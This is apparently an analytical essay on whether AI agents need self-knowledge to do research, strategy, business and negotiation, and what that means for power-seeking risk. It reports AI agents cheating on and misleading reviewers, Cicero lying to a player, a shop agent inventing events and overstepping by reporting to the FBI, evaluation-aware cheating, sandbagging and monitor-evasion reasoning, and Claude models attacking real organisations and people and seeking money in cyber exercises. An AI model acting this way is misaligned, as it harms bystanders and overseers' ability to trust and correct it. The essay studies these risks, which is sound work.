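The agents also knew how the checks worked, which helped them write proposals that would pass. A few used this knowledge to cheat. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer.

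### Proofs that a computer can check

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The proof is 13 million lines long and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

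Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform built partly by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). It keeps a map of the theorems and how they depend on one another, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. The platform also made checking faster and let agents search for results they could reuse, so the map may not be the only reason the project succeeded. None of these improvements gave the agents information about themselves.

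The agents ran on an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's tendency to guess when it lacks information would do little harm in Lean, which rejects a false step however confident the agent was. Poor self-knowledge here mostly leads to wasted attempts.

A second project, described in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), produced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom's staff gave dozens of agents an initial blueprint and directed them for 24 days. The project also found an issue in one published argument and worked around it.

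In both projects, people had chosen the theorem, and the agents had an existing proof to follow. The agents still had to decide which of thousands of smaller results to attempt, but they could use Lean to check whether they had succeeded.

### Choosing what to study

Most research directions have no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety research involves many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If agents make systematic errors on these tasks and neither they nor people notice, developers could feel sure that an unsafe system is safe.

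*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one such task, choosing between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, spending about ten minutes on each, including discussion with a partner. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher felt strongly confident about and scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

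The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the others on between 41% and 59%. If a model guessed on all 92 pairs, its score would have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points

so about 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 was at the edge of that range, and all the other models were inside it.

Ignorance of the situation could explain some of this, because a model has to know what the researchers were looking for. They worked from written guidelines, under which each project would have two people, four months and a monthly computing budget of $15,000 per person, and they were to judge the idea itself rather than how well it answered the question that prompted it. The table shows how accurate models were with and without these guidelines.

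| Model | Without guidelines | With guidelines | Share of the gap to 77% closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 5% |

Facts about the researchers seem to have added little. In one version of the test, models learned who the researchers were, what experience they had and when they had done the scoring, and had to predict one researcher's preference. In another, models had the same guidelines but gave their own opinion. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy was about 52% in both versions. Opus 5 did 11 points better when it gave its own opinion, while Grok 4.5 did 8 points better when it predicted the researcher's. The two versions differ in the task as well as in the information, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the information.

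Knowing its own habits might help a model somewhat. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite guidelines against this. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs. A model aware of these habits could try to correct them, but developers can also hide the question and average over both orders. The main results are poor even though they already average over both orders and over versions with and without the question.

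Missing self-knowledge therefore explains little of the weakness. Disagreement with a few people may explain more, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred choices.

Models do much better at designing a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, which Sherburn (2026) tested in *TasteVal*, with a separate agent writing the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). On that estimate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved with 40. Each result in *TasteVal* helps the model correct its next attempt, whereas a model that picks a proposal in *TASTE* never learns how the project would have gone.

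*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse when it compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, this comparison measures resemblance to what researchers did, and a good proposal might not resemble it.

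Knowing its own chance of success does matter when an agent chooses projects for itself. Suppose project A is worth 10 points and the agent has a 30% chance of completing it, while project B is worth 5 points and the agent has an 80% chance. Project B is better, averaging 4 points against 3. An agent that thinks it has an 80% chance at both will choose A and lose a quarter of the expected value. *TASTE* doesn't measure this, because its projects were for people to carry out.

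### When the subject is a system like oneself

AI research requires knowledge of AI systems. In an early study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 could not have done this without learning how a Claude model misbehaves and which training reduces that misbehavior.

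*TASTE* includes a proposal to study whether a monitored model could use response times and other traces to get past its monitor. A model can't judge that proposal without thinking about what a monitored model can observe, so a developer who wants its opinion can't withhold that information.

The developer could still leave out the self-locating part. An agent could study Claude models without knowing that it is one, like the actor with amnesia who reads about Brad Pitt. This would probably do little harm to its research. Models predict their own behaviour no better than they predict that of AI agents in general, so the agent would gain little from using itself as an example, and it would learn more by running an experiment on the model it is studying. Keeping it ignorant would be harder, since an agent that knows how Claude models write and reason could easily infer that it is one.

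### Cicero and its allies

An AI strategist might not know who its opponents are, how long the contest will last, what it has already promised or whether the contest is real. These facts affect who it should trust, when it should break an agreement and how much it should risk.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, involves several of these decisions. Seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nobody gets far without allies. In 2022 researchers at Meta published Cicero, a program that plays the game with people:

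1. It predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It plans its own moves, along with moves that it would like its allies to make.
3. A language model writes messages that fit this plan.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense or would give away too much.

In planning, Cicero balances the value of a move against how likely a person would be to make it, since allies find it hard to work with a player they don't understand. It chooses a move *a* with a probability proportional to

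τ(a) × e^(u(a) / λ)

where τ is the probability that a person would make the move, *u* is its expected value, and λ sets how closely Cicero follows human habits. Suppose people make one move 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and their values are 0.1 and 0.3. When λ is 1, Cicero chooses the less common, better move 23% of the time. When λ is 0.1, it does so 65% of the time.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. To play, it needed information about which country it was playing and what it had said to whom, but not the fact that it was an AI. When its server went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend, according to a survey of AI deception by Peter Park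 and colleagues. The reply was false, but there is no sign that it put Cicero at a disadvantage in the game.

Cicero's success is weaker evidence about persuasion. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled to deceive and persuade them. The league also simplified the problem, because the rules were fixed and the other players didn't know that one of them was a program.

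### How long will this last?

Outside a board game, a strategist may not know how long a relationship will continue. Take the earlier example in which two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while an agent that betrays a cooperative partner earns 5. Suppose that they now play repeatedly, that the partner cooperates until betrayed and never again afterwards, and that after each round there is a probability δ of another. The average totals are

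always cooperate: 3 / (1 − δ)

always betray: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

so cooperation is better when δ is above 0.5. If the chance of another round is 90%, cooperating earns 30 points and betrayal 14. If it is 25%, cooperating earns 4 and betrayal about 5.3. An agent that wrongly expects a short relationship loses more than half of what it could have earned, and one that wrongly expects a long relationship loses a quarter.

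In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of a similar game and varied the chance that a match would end. Google's Gemini models adapted, cooperating much less when matches were likely to be short. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did badly against hostile opponents. Having a fact about the situation was therefore not enough, because some models didn't act on it. In Payne's later simulations of nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

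Knowing who the opponent is can also matter. Olivia Long and Carter Teplica found in 2025 that models changed how much they contributed to a common pot when told that the other player was a copy of themselves. They did not always become more cooperative, so the study is evidence that models use this information, but not that it helps them play better.

### An AI shopkeeper

Running a business also takes strategy, but the strategy plays out more slowly. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but lost money.

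This was the agent that promised to wear a blazer and tie while delivering products. The day before, it had described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. When staff pointed out that it had no body, it tried to alert Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April, wrongly decided that it had been altered as a joke, and went back to work.

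The episode is the clearest known case of a working agent being wrong about what it was, but it explains little of the money the agent lost. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. It needed to track its costs and resist pressure from customers, and a shopkeeper who understood neural networks perfectly could still fail at both.

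The agent made this mistake even though it had been told in its instructions that it was a digital agent and that people would do the physical work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but noted that parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, the agent had been told that it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses became rare. The agent was still easy to mislead about who had authority, and staff once convinced it that an employee had been elected its chief executive.

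In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, a false belief about the business did more damage. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock before a delivery had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, the model reported the charge to the FBI. It could have checked the delivery records to find out whether the goods had arrived.

### What a misjudged fallback costs

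A negotiator has to know its fallback, which is what it will get if the talks fail, and its authority, which is what it may agree to. Suppose an agent is selling a machine for a company that has another offer of $60,000. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $60,000 to $100,000. Suppose also that each side takes the other's limit at face value and they split the difference, so that

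price = (seller's believed fallback + buyer's limit) / 2

and there is no sale if the buyer's limit is below the seller's believed fallback. The company then accepts the other offer.

| Believed fallback | Talks that end in a sale | Average gain over $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 100% | $0 |
| $60,000 (correct) | 100% | $10,000 |
| $70,000 | 75% | $13,125 |
| $80,000 | 50% | $12,500 |
| $90,000 | 25% | $8,125 |
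| $100,000 | 0% | $0 |

An agent that underestimates its fallback by $20,000 loses the whole benefit of negotiating. One that moderately overestimates its fallback does better than one that knows the true value, because it holds out for more. But an agent with accurate beliefs could get the same result by asking for more, and it could stop holding out when the buyer was about to leave.

An agent can lose money by either underestimating or overestimating its authority. Suppose it knows its fallback but wrongly thinks it needs approval for any price below $75,000. This affects the three quarters of buyers whose limit is under $90,000. If half of them leave while the agent waits for an answer, its average gain falls from $10,000 to about $7,200. If the agent instead promises free installation without the authority to offer it, and honouring the promise costs the company $15,000, an average gain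 of $10,000 becomes a loss of $5,000.

The fallback and the authority are facts about the company, which can write both down in two sentences. None of these losses depends on whether the agent knows which model it is.

### Negotiations between AI agents

Large studies suggest that agents can negotiate competently with a briefing of this kind, though they don't always stay within its limits. In 2025 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held an international competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents tended to do better, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share, lessons that would also suit a human negotiator.

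Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues, also in 2025, had models bargain over consumer products. Some buyers agreed to pay more than their budget, and some sellers accepted prices below cost. These agents had been told their limits and broke them anyway, so a longer briefing might not have helped. A payment system that rejects anything over budget would have prevented the overspending.

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from the same year, agents often accepted the first reasonable offer, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over better ones. An agent that knew it had this habit could wait for more offers, or a program could collect the offers and present them together.

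In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals. Agents running on a stronger model got better prices than those running on a weaker one, but the people with weaker agents didn't notice. Someone who knew that their agent was outmatched could set a firm minimum price or sell elsewhere. The agent's owner can use this knowledge as well as the agent can, provided that someone has measured the difference between the agents.

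### How much would a written briefing recover?

The table lists the facts that seem to matter most in each domain.

| Domain | Most costly to lack | Can a short briefing supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research with a clear test | The state of the project and earlier results | Only at the start; after that, the agents need a shared record |
| Choosing research projects | What makes a project valuable, and the agent's chance of completing it | Partly |
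| Strategy | The time horizon, the other players and past promises | Mostly, if someone knows them |
| Running a business | Costs, deliveries and who is in charge | Only with live records |
| Negotiation | The fallback and the limits of authority | Yes |

A briefing helps most in negotiation. In the machine example, it would recover the full $10,000 for an agent that had underestimated its fallback by $20,000, as long as the agent used the briefing. In *TASTE*, written guidelines closed between 5% and 45% of the gap to human researchers for the five models in the table, and no one has found written guidance that closes the rest. In the Fermat project, even a perfect briefing would have been out of date within hours, because dozens of agents were constantly changing the proof.

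Very little of this information is about what the agent is. The main exception is its ability, which affects which projects it should choose and whether it should negotiate at all. A developer can describe that ability in the briefing only if there is a record of how the agent did at similar work.

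## If competence does not need self-knowledge, is the risk from power-seeking AI smaller?

An agent doesn't need to know what it is to do much of the research, trading and negotiating that people want. Carlsmith's main reason for expecting developers to build strategically aware planners is that they are useful. Competence without self-knowledge weakens this reason, but less than it first appears to, because strategic awareness is an understanding of how power works in the world. An agent could have plenty of it and still know very little about itself.

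### How much would the risk fall?

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk multiplies a series of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true. In 2021 he gave a 65% chance that systems with his three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to build them. His overall estimate of existential catastrophe was about 5%, so his remaining four premises had a combined probability of about 10%:

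0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 ≈ 0.05

If nothing else changed, lowering the 80% to 40% would halve the total to about 2.5%. Lowering it to 20%, the figure from his most sceptical reviewer, would reduce the total to just over 1%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but a lower probability for the incentives would reduce that estimate in the same proportion.

How far Carlsmith's 80% should fall depends on how strong a version of the claim is true. He already accepted that some systems do well at some tasks without strategic awareness, so the weakest version shouldn't change his figure.

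Suppose instead that lacking self-knowledge or situational awareness barely hurts performance on ordinary tasks. Most of the economy could then run on systems with little strategic awareness, and Carlsmith thinks such systems might help people manage the riskier, more strategically aware ones. But a company or army that wanted to automate its strategy would still have a reason to build the riskier systems, and a few of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

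Only the strongest version of the claim, in which AI systems without self-knowledge or situational awareness do almost as well even at research, strategy and persuasion, would remove the main incentive to build strategically aware planners. Carlsmith wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if such planners were not uniquely useful for some of these tasks. In his view, doing without them would reduce the risk but severely limit what AI could do. If AI could do nearly as much without them, a cautious developer would not lose customers to a reckless one, and a government could restrict such systems without giving up much capability.

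The failures of the remaining systems would also be easier to deal with. Carlsmith compares such failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can do a lot of harm with the power it already has, but it won't resist attempts to stop it.

An agent could plausibly be highly competent without knowing what it is, but it is much less plausible that it could be so without knowledge of power. Cicero didn't need to know it was an AI to play Diplomacy well, but it did need to predict what would follow from taking territory or losing an ally. An AI business or military strategist would also need to make such predictions to do its job well.

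### Properties that nobody needs

Even if strategic awareness turned out to be useless, it could still come with the cheapest training method or develop as a by-product. The second reason would be weaker, however. Carlsmith notes that how likely it is to develop as a by-product depends partly on how useful it is, because intensive training tends to produce the kinds of thinking that help a system succeed.

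The cheapest way to build a competent model is to train it on internet text, and a model trained that way will learn about elections, wars and takeovers whether or not its job requires it.

This would still be an easier problem than the one Carlsmith describes. Suppose removing the knowledge adds 3% to a model's cost without making it less useful. A firm in close competition might not pay the extra 3% voluntarily, but a law that made every firm pay it would cost customers very little. If removing the knowledge also made the model 30% less useful, firms and governments would have a much stronger reason to resist or evade such a law.

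### Which knowledge does power-seeking require?

Carlsmith expects capable planners to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. A system working on a long project, for example, will do better if it has more money and computing power and if nobody switches it off. The table lists what a system would lose without each kind of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Could a system seek power without it? | What it would lose |
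|---|---|---|
| How its own processing works | Yes | Very little |
| What it is able to do | Yes | It would misjudge which plans would succeed |
| Which system it is, and where | Yes, in a general way | It would have trouble protecting a particular computer or telling a test from real use |
| What its overseers want and can see | Yes, if it acts openly | It could not reliably hide what it was doing |
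| How power works | Only out of habit | It could not work out that power would help it |

Poor introspection therefore doesn't protect against power-seeking. People who can't say why they made a choice can still run for office. Knowledge of how power works matters most, although a system might learn to gather resources without it, simply because training rewarded that behavior. Carlsmith considers this possibility but thinks the argument for power-seeking risk is strongest when it assumes that the system plans.

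In his later work, Carlsmith suggested that a model might need little self-locating information to start behaving well in training as a way of gaining power afterwards. A model that didn't know its name or who built it could still reason that, "whoever it is" and whenever it is running, scoring well now and acquiring power later would probably serve its goals.

One objection is that different developers reward different things, so a model with no idea which kind of system it is can't tell what would earn a high score. Carlsmith agreed that the model would need some idea of what its training rewards, and that it would score higher if that idea were more accurate. But it wouldn't need to know which server it was running on. Withholding self-locating facts would therefore make the model less effective but wouldn't reliably stop it, and an agent with free use of a computer could look up many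 of those facts.

### Does overconfidence limit dangerous plans?

A system that misjudges its own abilities may be bad at carrying out dangerous plans. Barkan and colleagues, who offered models programming contracts, argue that overconfidence currently limits the risk from several kinds of misbehaviour. One is sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms on a test, for instance to hide a dangerous ability.

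Suppose a system is aiming to score 40 out of 100 on a test and estimates it can answer 80% of the questions correctly. It tries its best on 50 of them, expecting to get 40 right, and deliberately answers the other 50 wrong. If it can answer only 60% correctly, it will score 30. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for people to notice.

They also consider attempts to evade human oversight. If being caught by a monitor would be nine times as bad for a system as evading it would be good, an attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 90%. A system that estimates its chances at 95% will make the attempt. If its real chance is 60%, the monitor will catch it four times in ten, and each failure will warn its developers.

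But a system that knew its real chance was 60% would not have tried. Overconfidence makes a given plan more likely to fail, but it also leads the system to attempt more plans. The extra failures improve safety only if people notice them and respond. If nobody does, the system may eventually succeed despite poor odds. With a 5% chance of success each time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

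This protection may not last, either. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly, and some of the models they tested already made better decisions after feedback on their failures. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve calibration, since a well-calibrated agent wastes less of its customers' money.

### What leading models know already

The leading AI systems have a good deal of situational awareness, whether or not they need it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

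This awareness also seems to affect what models do. In 43% of the transcripts from its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three other recent models, the figure was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

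In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it often cheated. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but if it holds more widely, tests will make such models look more honest than they are. Developers have no obvious use for a model that behaves better when a task looks like a test, so usefulness is probably not the only reason that models acquire situational awareness.

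### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Each model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth, and the models interpreted their situation differently in each.

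During the incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. It usually described what it found as part of the simulation, and otherwise did not address whether it was real. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems.

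An internal research model did investigate, running tests and concluding that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It read 31% of the evidence from this period as a sign that the system was real, while a fresh copy of the model read 66% that way. The original model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but this may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

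Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or were trying to evade oversight.

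The best evidence for this revised view comes from replays in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real. At one point in the run, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model said its surroundings were real or expressed uncertainty from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned its original plan every time only when told unambiguously that the system was real, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

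A separate incident supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes that suggested or stated that its target was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

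Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear mismatch between words and actions when asked only whether the target was real.

Ignorance is therefore only part of the explanation, because these models could often reach the right conclusion about their situation when asked but didn't use it when deciding what to do. Understanding its situation accurately makes a model safer only if the model acts on that understanding.

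The incidents are still good evidence that a model can do skilled work for many hours while giving a false account of where it is. They are weaker evidence that it can succeed while doing so, because Mythos 5 spent most of its time on a plan that took it outside the exercise and was still working on it when the session timed out. It also looked for money and accounts that would help, which it could do without knowing whether it was acting in the real world or a simulated one, as long as it knew how the world works. This is a minor example of seeking resources as a means to an end, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the model wanted lasting power.

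The incidents also show a danger in keeping models ignorant. Telling a model that it is cut off from the world is a form of task scoping, and it is safe only while the claim is true. Once the isolation fails, the false belief gives the model a reason to do things it might otherwise refuse, and it can also mislead overseers. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning convinced the monitor that the surroundings were simulated.

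### Catastrophe without strategic awareness

A system may not need any strategic awareness to contribute to a catastrophe, because people can supply that awareness. Suppose a government has a system that is far better than any expert at hacking and persuasion but has no plans of its own. Officials choose the targets, decide when to act and when to hide, and give the system one job at a time. Similarly, the people who built Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had the understanding of power that the program lacked.

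The officials and the system together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, just as the modules of his imaginary company do, but the remedies for misuse by people differ from those for a system that pursues power for its own purposes. Laws, access controls and ordinary intelligence work can be effective against people who misuse a system, but would do much less against a system of that kind. The number of people involved in misuse also limits how many systems they can direct at once.

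Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking mainly because he thinks people should be able to notice and contain other kinds of harm before they threaten humanity's future. This is persuasive for a faulty program that its owners want to switch off, but less so when the owners want the harm to continue or when the system has helped someone make a pathogen. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses, though unintelligent, are closer to power-seeking AI than nuclear contamination is, because they spread by copying themselves.

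If competence doesn't require self-knowledge or strategic awareness, then systems powerful enough to help someone seize power could arrive before any system that seeks power for itself. Someone who wanted to seize power might also prefer such systems, since a system with no plans of its own would have no reason to turn against its user.
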